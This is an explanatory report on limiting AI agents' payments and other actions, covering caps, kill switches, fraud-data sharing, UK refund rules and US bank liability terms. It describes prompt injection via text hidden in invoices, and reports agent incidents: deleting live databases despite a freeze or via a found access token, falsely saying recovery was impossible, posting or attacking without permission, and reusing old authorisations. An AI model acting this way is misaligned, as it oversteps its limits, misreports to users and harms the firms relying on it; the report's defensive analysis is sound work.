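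A spending cap protects the user less when an agent has a good reason to spend quickly. An agent that buys €5 of data a second needs €18,000 an hour, and a cap that high allows a large loss. The user could instead release, say, €500 at a time and have a program check that the data bought with the last €500 arrived and was usable before releasing more. At that speed, the agent would need another €500 every 100 seconds. If the program stops the payments when a check fails, the user can lose at most €500, plus any losses the checks miss.

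### Stopping an agent, and payments already on their way

RBI proposed a kill switch for India that would stop all digital payments from an account at once and override all the customer's other settings. It wanted banks to check identity strictly before turning payments back on. RBI acknowledged that customers might press the switch by accident, and that it might not help if a fraudster controlled their phone. According to RBI's discussion paper, Singapore's banks already let customers lock their online banking through an app or hotline, and some Australian banks offer a similar "digital padlock".

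For an agent, the switch has to cancel the credentials as well as shut down the software. If the firm only shuts the agent down, a thief who has copied its payment key can keep using it. Helper agents that the agent started may also still be running. It's safer to cancel the credentials first.

Even a good switch doesn't reach every payment that has already left the agent.

| Where the payment is | Can the user still stop it? |
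|---|---|
| Waiting in the agent's own queue | Yes, if the switch also empties the queue |
| On hold at the bank | Yes, by asking the bank to cancel it |
| Card payment approved but not yet collected | Sometimes, if the shop agrees, and the user can dispute it later |
| Instant transfer already sent | No, the bank can only ask for the money back |
| x402 payment signed but not yet settled | Perhaps, by moving the coins out of the wallet before it settles |
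| Subscription or standing instruction | Only if the switch covers it |

If India exempts mandates and standing instructions, as RBI suggested, the switch there won't cover the last row.

Signed x402 payments may stay valid for about five minutes. An agent signing five €1 payments a second signs 1,500 in that time, so in the worst case €1,500 could still leave the wallet after the switch has worked. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* describes systems that wait even longer, in which agents exchange signed payments privately and settle only the total on a blockchain later. A program monitoring the wallet's balance would detect nothing unusual until then.

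A spending cap can cover payments that haven't settled yet if it counts each one when the agent signs it. With a €200 cap, the agent can then never have more than €200 of payments outstanding, whatever the user does with the kill switch.

Some stops should be automatic, because a person can't press a button within 40 seconds of a fault they don't know about. A program could suspend an agent after a burst of refusals or a second payment for the same invoice. But if three failed payments suspend an agent, a hostile seller could deliberately cause three failures and leave the firm unable to pay anyone. It would be better to suspend payments to that seller first, and suspend the whole agent only if similar problems occur with other sellers.

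Some unconfirmed payments may have gone through just before the stop, so when payments restart, the agent's software should check what happened to each one before resending any. The agent itself should not be able to turn payments back on.

### Many agents, each within its limit

Agents that run on the same model can fail in the same way even when no criminal is involved. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts across all versions of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of AI models as long-term assistants, agents tried to repeat 69 operations they had already completed, and Gemini accounted for 59 of these. In one case, the agent finished the job and then reused the old authorisation on three later days. The test environment rejected the repeats, but a payment system without a record of completed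 purchases might have paid each time.

These results show that particular mistakes cluster in particular models, but not that every copy of a model makes the same mistake at the same moment. A software update is more likely to cause simultaneous mistakes. If a new version mishandles retries, every firm that installs it may start making duplicate payments within hours. Providers can reduce the risk by giving an update to a few agents first and comparing their payments with the others' for a day or two.

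Limits on individual agents don't give a company a sensible overall limit. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each with a €200 daily cap, and each starts making five €1 payments a second. After 40 seconds the company has lost €10,000, and every agent has stayed within its cap. With a shared cap of €1,000 a day, the agents would stop after four seconds.

Under a shared cap, one faulty agent can use up the money the other 49 need. The company could give each agent €100 a day within the €1,000 total, so it would take ten faulty agents to stop the rest. The company also needs someone to watch the total. Srivastava and Paul treat organisation-wide spending and the behaviour of "sibling agents" as evidence separate from an agent's own history, since 50 agents paying the same new seller on the same day may be suspicious even if each payment looks ordinary.

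The same problem exists across firms. If 1,000 firms each send €200 to a criminal's account, each paying bank sees one small payment, but the criminal's bank sees €200,000 arrive from strangers. RBI proposed a control at the receiving end. Unless its owner had shown a need for more, an account could receive at most ₹25 lakh a year (₹2.5 million, or somewhat under $30,000). The bank would record any money above that limit but not let the owner spend it until they had shown that the payments were genuine. If they couldn't do so within about 30 days, the bank would return the money.

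Such a limit works whether people or agents sent the payments, and however quickly they arrived. Criminals would respond by using more accounts, but recruiting or opening each one takes some effort. The limit would also catch honest people who sell a house or start a successful business, so the bank would need staff to check their documents promptly.

### Secret limits, shared data and automated defences

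If attackers learn rules from refusals, a bank could hide the rules. Lunghi and colleagues argue that card fraud is a partial exception to the old principle that a system shouldn't rely on secrecy. A skilled attacker might discover how one detector works, but would find it hard to keep doing so on a large scale each time the bank retrains it.

Secrecy protects a simple number, such as a fixed spending limit, less well. If the limit is between £0 and £1,000, an attacker can find it to the nearest pound from ten approvals or refusals, because each one can halve the range. Hiding the limit also hinders honest agents, since an agent can't plan a £230 trip without knowing whether it may spend £200 or £300. Spending caps should therefore be safe even if everyone knows them. It makes more sense to keep secret how the bank weighs evidence of fraud, which an honest agent doesn't need to know.

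Random checks are harder for attackers to learn than fixed limits, and splitting a payment into smaller ones (structuring) makes review more likely. Suppose a firm reviews a random 10% of its agent's payments, including small ones. A single £1,800 payment has a 10% chance of review. If the agent splits it into 20 payments of £90, the chance of at least one review is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. An attacker who knows the 10% rate still can't predict which payments the firm will choose. The drawback is that the firm also reviews 10% of honest payments. That is about four a month for an agent that pays 40 suppliers monthly, but one every two seconds for an agent that makes five payments a second.

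Sharing data is the best answer to attacks that criminals spread thinly. A card network can combine data on card testing from thousands of shops and see a pattern that no single shop could. Visa reports that the volume of card testing rose 35% in the year to the first half of 2026. It also reports that it blocked three times as many test payments as in the previous six months, and that losses linked to tested cards fell 21.4% from a year earlier. The number of blocked payments is weak evidence because it rises whenever thieves try more often. The fall in losses is better evidence, although Visa measured it itself and other changes, such as wider use of tokens, probably helped.

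Banks could share similar data about transfers. RBI is prototyping a system that would give the paying bank a risk score for the payee before each payment. An agent's bank could use the score as it would for a person, and the agent wouldn't need to understand it. This should help most when many agents pay the same criminal, because the first few payments or complaints can protect the firms that haven't paid yet. But at machine speed, the first and last payments may be very close together. If 1,000 agents pay within a minute, complaints that take an hour to arrive are too late to protect any of their firms, and the score has to be based on the sudden inflow alone.

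Shared data can also spread mistakes. If the score wrongly marks an honest printing company as a fraudster, every bank may refuse to pay it at once, and its customers' agents will look for another supplier. A criminal might also file false complaints to damage a competitor. The payee needs a quick way to find out what happened and correct the record.

Visa's answer to faster attacks is to automate the defence too, because manual review puts an organisation at a disadvantage. An automatic stop that takes one second would limit the agent in the example to about €5 in payments. But at 18,000 payments an hour, a check that wrongly flags just one honest payment in 1,000 would stop the agent 18 times an hour. The automatic response therefore has to be mild, such as pausing payments to one payee for a minute while another program compares the payment with the order.

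If the automated defence is a language model, it needs the same protection from planted text as any other second check, and it helps to limit what it can do. If it can lower a cap or pause a payee, but never raise a cap or approve a new account, an attacker who deceives it can delay payments to honest suppliers but can't use it to get money.

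## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly?

How much a bank spends on automated defences depends partly on what fraud costs it, so liability, meaning who has to bear a loss, is also a control. It takes effect after the payment, but a bank that expects to refund the victim has a reason to stop the next fraudulent payment. The UK has tried this with ordinary bank transfers since 2024. The law on payments by agents is mostly unsettled, and in late 2026 several large US banks changed their terms to put the loss on the customer.

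### How a refund rule prevents fraud

Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to APP fraud, and better detection software would prevent £4 million of that at a cost of £1.5 million a year. If the bank refunds 20% of losses, the software saves it only £800,000 a year, so the bank has no financial reason to buy it. If the bank has to bear half of every loss, the software saves it £2 million a year, which is more than the software costs.

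If the software cost £3 million, it would still prevent more fraud than it cost, but a bank that bears half the losses wouldn't buy it. Splitting the loss between two banks therefore weakens each one's incentive to prevent fraud. There is still a good reason to split it, because only the sending bank can question the payer and only the receiving bank can close the criminal's account.

Liability works as a control only if whoever bears the losses can reduce them. Customers who bear all the losses will be more careful, but they can't install detection software at their bank.

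### The UK rule

Before October 2024, UK banks refunded victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost, according to Frontier Economics. Other firms refunded 17%, not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing.

The sending bank must now normally refund an eligible victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the receiving bank pays half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100. It may also refuse a customer who did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring a relevant warning or failing to report the fraud promptly. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most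 transfers between a person's own accounts, or disputes over the quality of goods.

If a bookkeeper at a very small firm paid the £840 on the doctored invoice, the firm would get at least £740 back, with each bank paying about half of the refund. The firm would still owe the real supplier £840.

### Fraud in the first year

Frontier Economics evaluated the rule for the regulator, using monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of the UK's instant transfers. It compared scams that took place in the rule's first year with those in 2023, and treated most of 2024 as a transition period because firms already knew the rule was coming. The value of scams fell by an average of 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of smaller scams. The share of losses that firms refunded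 rose from 54% to 65%.

The evaluation had no control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since banks told Frontier they had other reasons to improve their controls. Fraud might also have risen without the rule, in which case the rule's effect was larger than 21%.

Frontier's main evidence that the rule had an effect is that fraud fell most at the firms with the highest rates beforehand. Those firms had the most room to improve, and many firms said in interviews and a survey that the rule had led them to invest. But firms that had an unusually bad year in 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Introducing the rule at some firms six months earlier than at others would have been a better test, although fraudsters might have moved between the two groups, as they did when only some banks checked payees' names.

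The Payment Systems Regulator is more confident and attributes the whole £73 million to the rule. It also reports that firms now refund 97% of claims within the rule's scope, so the rule probably excludes most of the losses that firms still don't refund.

The rule also costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention, claims and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Some fraud may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses from international APP fraud rose by £39 million a year, and Frontier couldn't establish how much of that the rule caused. If the rule caused all of it, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.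 The evaluation is fairly good evidence that banks respond to liability, but it doesn't show precisely how much fraud the rule prevented.

### Why UK Finance reports a rise

UK Finance (2026) reported a 19% rise in APP fraud for 2025, which seems to contradict Frontier. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance dates each scam to when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier dates it to when the victim made the payment.

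Suppose a customer paid into a fake investment scheme in March 2024, discovered the fraud in June 2025 and had the claim settled that September. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, while Frontier counts it in March 2024, before the rule began. If another customer paid in March 2025 but still believed in the investment when Frontier collected its data that December, neither counts the loss. UK Finance's 2025 figure therefore includes a lot of old fraud, and Frontier's first year leaves out recent fraud that victims had not yet noticed. According to UK Finance, victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed.

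UK Finance also includes business and international payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier reports that the two datasets agree if it counts by claim date and excludes investment scams. This explanation is reasonable for 2025 but less convincing for the 22% rise in the first half of 2026, since fewer of those claims should date from before October 2024. Someone should recount the first year in 2027, when more of the slow cases will have come to light.

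### When the fraudster deceives software

UK law becomes unclear if an agent, not the bookkeeper, pays the doctored invoice. The firm could argue that the payment was unauthorised, but RUSI explains that a payer can consent in advance without approving each payment. The bank can therefore argue that the firm consented when it let the agent settle invoices below £1,000. The firm can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not a stranger who hid text in a PDF.

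The outcome may depend on what the firm allowed. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose payees. A firm that gave only the narrower permission has a much better case that the disputed payment fell outside it, especially if a signed mandate or written list records the limits.

The firm could instead claim under the APP fraud rule. For the rule to apply, the fraudster must "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but the owner never saw the invoice. A bank could refuse the claim by arguing that the fraudster deceived only software.

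It would make more sense to treat deceiving the agent as deceiving the firm. The fraudster sent the invoice to get the firm's money, and the owner relied on the agent as other owners rely on a bookkeeper. The receiving bank is also in the same position whether the fraudster deceives a person or an agent, because it holds the criminal's account and can close it. If the rule excluded agents, the receiving bank would bear none of the loss from these payments, and fraudsters would have a reason to target agents instead of people.

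The rule lets a bank refuse to reimburse a customer who ignored a warning. This fits agents badly because the warning may have appeared only on a screen that the agent clicked through. A warning should count against the customer only if it reached a person. The bank could instead judge the customer's care by the access they gave the agent, since a customer who lets an agent pay any amount to any account has taken little care.

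Banks can deduct up to £100 from each refund. A criminal who takes £90 from each of 1,000 users gets £90,000, and if every bank makes the full deduction, nobody receives a refund. The banks then have no direct financial reason to stop small frauds, which are the ones a low spending cap lets through.

### Disputing a card payment

Card payments have an older refund system, the chargeback. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which usually credits the money provisionally and sends the dispute to the shop's bank. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, such as a delivery record. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. A shop that loses the dispute gives up the money and often the goods, and usually pays a fee. Networks also penalise shops with too many disputes.

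If the goods never arrive, the cardholder can dispute the purchase as usual, even if an agent ordered them. A dispute is harder if an honest shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered but the user didn't want it. The user would then have to argue that the purchase was unauthorised, which the issuing bank may be unable to judge. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper allowed.

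Who bears the loss also depends on the type of card. US law lets credit card users dispute a charge for goods that a shop did not deliver as agreed. For debit cards, the law mainly covers unauthorised payments and processing errors, although card network rules often give debit users some of the same protection. Users are therefore safer giving a shopping agent a credit card than direct access to a bank account.

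### US rules on handing over access

In the US, Regulation E limits what consumers, but not businesses, can lose from unauthorised electronic transfers. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft bears at most $50 of the loss. The limit rises if they report it later.

A consumer who gives someone else access to their account bears the whole loss if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official interpretation gives relatives and colleagues as examples and doesn't mention AI agents, according to a Korean news article on the US banks' new terms (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*).

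The company that runs an agent may count as a person, though the agent itself is not one. If so, the consumer gave that company access and bears the loss when the agent exceeds its instructions. A court might instead treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, and find that the consumer made the payment, which would also leave the consumer with the loss. A consumer could argue that the exception for shared access covers only people, so an agent's unwanted payment is unauthorised and the bank must refund it.

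The US Consumer Bankers Association argues that the limits on consumers' losses may not apply when agents are involved. The lawyer John Lande warned in January that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability, using the example of a customer who blames the AI for a purchase (*New Reg E Liability*, 2026). No court or regulator appears to have settled who bears the loss.

### What the banks' new terms do

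Citi added a section on agents to its online user agreement in November 2026. The section cautions customers against using any outside agent. If a customer gives one their login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. The customer is responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and payments beyond what the customer allowed, except where the law provides otherwise. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi can block it at any time without notice. None of this applies to AI tools that Citi provides.

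The most aggressive clause covers stolen credentials. If someone steals the login details a customer gave an agent, Citi treats anything done with them as authorised. This goes well beyond the rule on shared access, because the customer never gave the thief anything. US law also bars agreements that waive consumers' rights under the statute behind Regulation E. A court may not enforce the clause, but it could still discourage customers from making valid claims.

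Citi's terms partly continue earlier practice. Another section of the same agreement already treats any use of a customer's login details as authorised, and makes business customers responsible for access by third parties. It also warns that the receiving bank may pay by account number even if the name doesn't match, and that the transfer may then be final. A US firm whose agent paid the doctored invoice would have little protection under these terms.

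An earlier version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* already made customers responsible for payments by anyone they gave their password to, even payments beyond what they had allowed. 송 reports that Citizens emailed customers in November 2026 to warn them that they are responsible for everything an AI assistant does. PNC changed its terms on 18 November and also declines responsibility for outside agents that customers let into their accounts. Wells Fargo followed on 24 November with terms that hold customers responsible even for transactions they didn't want or intend. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) also reports the change.

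Truist's version is closer to the existing law. Its *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* allows the bank to treat an agent's instructions as authorised, subject to applicable law, until the customer changes their login details or notifies the bank. The customer can therefore end their responsibility with one phone call. Truist allows agents only through connections it has approved, and it has not yet approved any.

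Some banks also keep agents out. In October, Citi said it doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and JPMorgan announced a similar block (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is restricting access while it works out who is liable, and thinks a person should approve money leaving an account. These banks have a commercial motive as well as a security one. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost banks money.

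In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that the technology could outpace consumer protection and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*).

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes the same concern about liability terms. Neither article reports a ruling. In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator plans a consultation on applying its refund rule more consistently. The consultation would be a good opportunity to state whether the rule covers payments made by a deceived agent.

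Under the rules as they stand, the five kinds of agent loss would probably end up as follows.

| What goes wrong | UK consumer's or very small firm's bank transfer | US consumer's bank transfer | Consumer's card purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's login details | The bank normally refunds it | The bank bears most of it if the user reports it quickly, but Citi's terms put it on the user | The issuer normally refunds it |
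| Planted text redirects a payment | Unclear | Probably the user bears it | The user can dispute it if nothing arrives |
| The agent pays twice by mistake | The user has to ask the payee for the money | The user has to ask the payee for the money | The user can dispute a double charge, but probably not a second order |
| The agent exceeds its instructions | It depends on what the user consented to | Probably the user, until they notify the bank | Unclear if the shop delivered what the agent ordered |
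| A genuine seller overcharges | The user has to pursue the seller | The user has to pursue the seller | The user can dispute a charge above the agreed price |

### User, bank, developer or merchant

There is a serious case for making the user pay. The user chooses the agent, decides what it can access and benefits from the time it saves. A user who knows that the bank will refund everything may connect a badly made agent to their main account with no spending cap. But users can't fix a model that follows instructions hidden in invoices. They may not even look for the fault, because if 1,000 firms lose €200 each to the same invoice, none of them has lost enough to investigate.

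Banks can see a payment before it leaves, hold it, and spread losses over millions of customers. The UK results suggest they invest in prevention when fraud costs them more. However, a bank usually doesn't know what the user told the agent, and it had no part in building or choosing the agent. A bank liable for every mistake by outside software would have good reason to block all such software, as several already do without that liability.

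Only the agent's developer can correct a fault for all users at once, and it often has the records that show what happened. At a conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. Providers can also steer users towards fraud without making any payment. In June, a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT's shopping answers included sites imitating the shoe brand Russell & Bromley, according to RUSI.

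If developers have to cover the losses, a small one could go bankrupt before it had paid most of its customers, because customers who share a model may all lose money at once. Insurance would help, and an insurer would probably require spending caps and approved payee lists. Some agents also have no obvious developer to charge. If a firm downloads an open model, writes its own instructions and connects the model to its bank, most of the mistakes may be the firm's own.

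Merchants already bear many card losses, and they can check an unusual order before shipping it. Because they profit from sales to agents, it also seems fair for them to accept some of the risk. But a merchant that correctly fills a valid order has done nothing wrong, and it will stop serving agents if it has to refund every regretted purchase. In the invoice case, no merchant can be charged for the loss because the real supplier never received the money.

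Who bears the loss should depend on what went wrong. The bank should pay if it let through a payment that broke a limit it had agreed to enforce, and the developer should pay if the agent departed from a clear instruction. A seller that overcharges should return the excess. The user should bear the cost if the agent made a poor choice within the limits the user set, such as buying shoes the user finds ugly.

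Working out which of these happened takes time and evidence that most users don't have. In clear cases of fraud, it would be better for the bank to refund the user first, up to a limit, and then recover a share from the receiving bank and the developer. UK banks already give such refunds when a person, rather than an agent, makes the payment. Banks would accept this arrangement more readily if it covered only agents from developers that had agreed to share the cost and keep proper records.

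### "The agent did it"

A right to refunds for agent mistakes also encourages customers to keep the goods and falsely blame the agent, as Hogan Lovells expects some to do. These claims are hard to disprove because agents do buy the wrong things.

Suppose a shop pays £45 for a pair of shoes and sells them for £60. If a customer falsely disputes the purchase and keeps the shoes, the shop loses the £45 and perhaps a £15 fee. With the fee, it needs the profit from four honest sales to make up for one false claim. If one sale in 100 leads to a false claim, the shop's profit falls by about 5%, and if one in ten does, it falls by half.

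The UK rule has not led to widespread careless or dishonest behaviour. The Payment Systems Regulator reports no evidence of the reckless consumer behaviour that some critics had predicted. This is only mildly reassuring, because just 24% of consumers knew about the rule, whereas customers who dispute an agent's purchases would know what they stood to gain.

The simplest protection against false claims is to make customers return the goods before they get a refund. A customer who falsely blames their agent to get free shoes then gains nothing, while one whose agent really made a mistake only has to mail the shoes back. This doesn't work for a hotel night the customer has already used, or for data they can copy.

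In those cases, someone has to compare the purchase with the user's instructions. A signed mandate and the agent's tool log are the best evidence. But a developer that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to keep incomplete logs. The rules could address this by requiring whoever reviews the purchase to assume the user is telling the truth whenever the developer should have kept a record and can't produce it.

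Patterns in claims also help distinguish false claims from agent errors. If a customer reports an unwanted purchase by their agent every month but never returns anything, the shop should doubt the next claim. The agent is probably at fault when hundreds of unconnected customers of one developer report the same mistake in the same week.

### Payments nobody can reverse

A stablecoin payment is normally final once it settles. The user has no card issuer to complain to and can get the money back only if the seller agrees to return it. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, but a freeze helps only if it happens before a thief exchanges them for something else, and an issuer is unlikely to investigate a disputed $5 purchase.

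A firm can refund a victim even when the payment can't be reversed. Instant bank transfers, like stablecoin payments, are final for most purposes, but UK banks refund victims from their own money whether or not they recover anything from the criminal. Stablecoin networks lack a firm that has promised to do this. The company that provides the wallet or the agent could make that promise and charge for it.

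For larger purchases, the user can pay into escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until the goods arrive. This protects the user against a seller that delivers nothing, but someone still has to decide whether the goods were right. An agent that needs a piece of data in two seconds can't use escrow.

For very small payments, a seller could leave a deposit that pays for refunds. The deposit should cover what the seller can collect before complaints arrive. A seller that receives 10,000 ten-cent payments a day and could cheat for three days before anyone noticed would need a $3,000 deposit. Handling each claim separately would cost far more than ten cents, so the deposit's operator would have to refund all the affected buyers together once enough of them had reported the same fault, though competitors could file false reports. A seller could also collect much faster than expected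 on its last day, so the operator would need to cap sales in line with the deposit.

When a user runs an open model with a wallet that only they control, there may be no firm responsible for any part of the payment. The user then bears whatever the agent loses, up to the wallet's balance.

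## Do the same controls work for actions other than payments?

A wallet's balance caps how much money an agent can lose, but it doesn't limit the harm the agent can do if it can also send email, delete files or publish code. Payment controls carry over well to actions that cost money. For most other actions, limiting what the agent can access works better than counting its actions.

### What payments have that other actions lack

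Losses from payments are all measured in money, so a bank can add a €10 loss to a €90 one and compare the total with a cap. Every payment from an account goes through the bank, which can refuse it and records the ones it allows. Each payment identifies its recipient by account number. A refund can also make up for a loss, because the money returned is worth the same as the money lost.

Most other actions lack several of the features that make payments easier to control. No common unit measures the harm of both a rude email to a client and a deleted database. An agent may be able to delete the same file through a website, a typed command or another program, and only one of those routes may have a check or keep a record. A deletion has no recipient, and anyone can download code that an agent posts on a public site. A firm can restore a deleted file if it has a copy, but it can't undo the disclosure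 of a patient list to a stranger.

Each control still has a counterpart for these actions, though some are much weaker than the original.

| Control | Sending messages | Deleting files | Renting cloud computers | Publishing code | Sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Messages a day | Files a day | Machines, hours and money | Releases a day | Records a day |
| Approved list | Known addresses | Folders the agent may change | Cheap types of machine | Named code stores | Named recipients for each kind of data |
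| Delay or undo | An outbox that waits | A trash folder | Automatic shutdown | A draft release | Links that expire, though copies survive |
| Scoring | Flag an odd attachment | Flag a mass deletion | Flag unusually large machines | Flag a public destination | Flag passwords and personal details |

A firm can partly rebuild the missing single channel. The payroll company Gusto sends its agents' calls to outside tools through one gateway with tight permissions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. An agent that can also run commands on a laptop may be able to bypass such a gateway, so the firm has to restrict those commands too.

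### Actions with a price

Renting cloud computers is the closest of these actions to a payment, because the provider charges for each machine. In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobby network that runs mostly on small servers. The agent rented far larger machines than the job needed. InfoQ (2026) describes a pattern in which an agent, or a thief with its credentials, spends thousands of dollars before anyone notices, because billing alerts run about a day behind.

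An agent that rents 20 machines at $5 an hour each will have run up a $2,400 bill by the time an alert arrives a day later. A spending cap on the user's card wouldn't prevent this, because the provider bills afterwards and the user still owes the money if the card is declined.

Google Cloud introduced its own spend cap in July (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud adds AI spend caps & early anomaly alerts*). The user sets a monthly budget for one service in one project, and Google pauses new use of that service once estimated costs exceed the budget. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists several gaps. The pause isn't instant, requests already in progress run to completion, and the user pays any costs above the budget. If someone lifts the cap, it doesn't apply again that month unless they raise the budget.

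The cap also covers only four services, such as access to Google's AI models. Rented machines and storage keep running and adding to the bill, so the cap wouldn't have stopped an agent like the one on DN42. A quota on the number and size of machines works better, because it limits the cost per hour. An agent limited to four machines at 50 cents an hour each can spend at most $48 a day. If each machine also shuts down after eight hours unless a person renews it, those four machines can cost at most $16 without a renewal.

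Caps and quotas of this kind also suit advertising, paid data and other services that charge by use. But they limit only what the user pays, which can be small even when the agent harms someone else. For example, an agent can attack a stranger's server from a machine that costs 50 cents an hour.

### Why counting messages fails

A limit of ten messages a day works well against spam, because the harm from spam grows with the number of messages. It does almost nothing against a leak. Suppose an agent answers customers' emails and can open a file of 40,000 customers. It could attach the whole file to a single email, which would count as one message, like any routine reply.

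A person's mistake shows how much damage one message can do. In February 2022, a British official emailed a spreadsheet with a hidden tab, according to the BBC's *Government unable to calculate Afghan data breach cost, watchdog says*. The spreadsheet contained the details of about 18,700 people who had applied to move to the UK from Afghanistan, where many were at risk from the Taliban. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) gives the Ministry of Defence's estimate of around £850 million for resettling 7,355 people because of the leak. The ministry didn't record the spending separately, and the National Audit Office lacks the evidence to be confident in the estimate.

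Counting records instead of messages would have caught that spreadsheet, if the software had also counted the hidden tab. But the number of records doesn't reliably measure harm either. Leaking one person's medical history can do more damage than leaking 1,000 delivery addresses, and a stolen password can do serious damage even though it's only a few characters long.

To compare ways of supervising Claude Code, Anthropic had a model rate different kinds of harm in past sessions on a single scale from 0 to 10. On the scale in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A firm can use such a scale to rank actions but not as a budget, because ten actions that score 1 don't do the same total harm as leaking all its code.

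Keeping the file away from the agent is safer. An agent that answers delivery questions needs one customer's order at a time. The firm can give it a lookup tool that returns a single order and works at most 50 times a day, which limits a leak to 50 records a day. The quota works because the agent has no other way to reach the data.

### Approved recipients and delayed sending

Misdirected email made up 21% of the data incidents that organisations reported to the UK's data regulator in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other kind, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). People often pick the wrong name from the suggestions in their email program. A list of approved recipients should stop many of these messages if it uses full addresses.

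Names are as unreliable for identifying computer systems as they are for identifying bank accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's computers. A configuration error had left the test connected to the internet, and a real company had the same name. The model attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. A control outside the model that allowed connections only to the test machines' network addresses would have blocked all four attacks.

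An approved payee can safely receive any money the firm owes it, but a list of approved email addresses must also specify which files each recipient may receive. For example, the accountant may see the payroll, but a customer on the same list may not. Claude Code similarly checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted when an agent sends code to an online repository. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the check blocked it.

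An agent can also leak data without sending a message. If it opens a web page and puts a customer's phone number in the page's address, the site's owner can read the number. The list therefore has to cover every outgoing connection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter default for its coding agent, Codex, which has no network access and can change files only in its current workspace. That is a good default for writing code, but a shopping agent needs network access to do its job.

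A message can cause harm even when it goes to the right people. In March 2026, a Meta employee asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without permission. Someone followed the advice and exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. A recipient list or a daily quota would have allowed the post. Restricting the agent to drafting posts could have prevented the exposure, if the employee had spotted the error. Garner Health, a US healthcare company, has set up Claude Code to block actions that communicate with other people, Hyrax reports.

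Delayed sending is the counterpart of a hold on a payment, and it too depends on a person or program checking the message during the delay. Gmail can hold a message for up to 30 seconds after the user presses send, which is enough for a person who notices a mistake immediately but not for an owner who checks on the agent once a day. Even a full day's delay would probably not have stopped the Afghan spreadsheet by itself, because the leak went undiscovered until August 2023, according to the immigration law site EIN. A more useful control would have been a program that opened the attachment during the delay, found the hidden tab and asked the sender about it.

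### Two deleted databases

Deletion is easier to remedy than a leak because the provider can keep the data for a while after it appears to be deleted, which engineers call soft deletion. This resembles a hold on a payment, except that the agent can keep working while the user still has time to reverse the action.

Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze evidently did not block the agent's commands, just as a spending limit written into a prompt does not block a payment. A quota on commands would have made little difference, because one command can empty a database.

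Keeping the live data in a separate database that the agent couldn't change would have prevented the loss. Replit introduced automatic separation afterwards. The agent had told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and got it back, which limited the harm. Users should therefore check the recovery options themselves rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

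The second case shows what can go wrong when a safeguard covers only one route. In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway hosted the database. In its account, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command.

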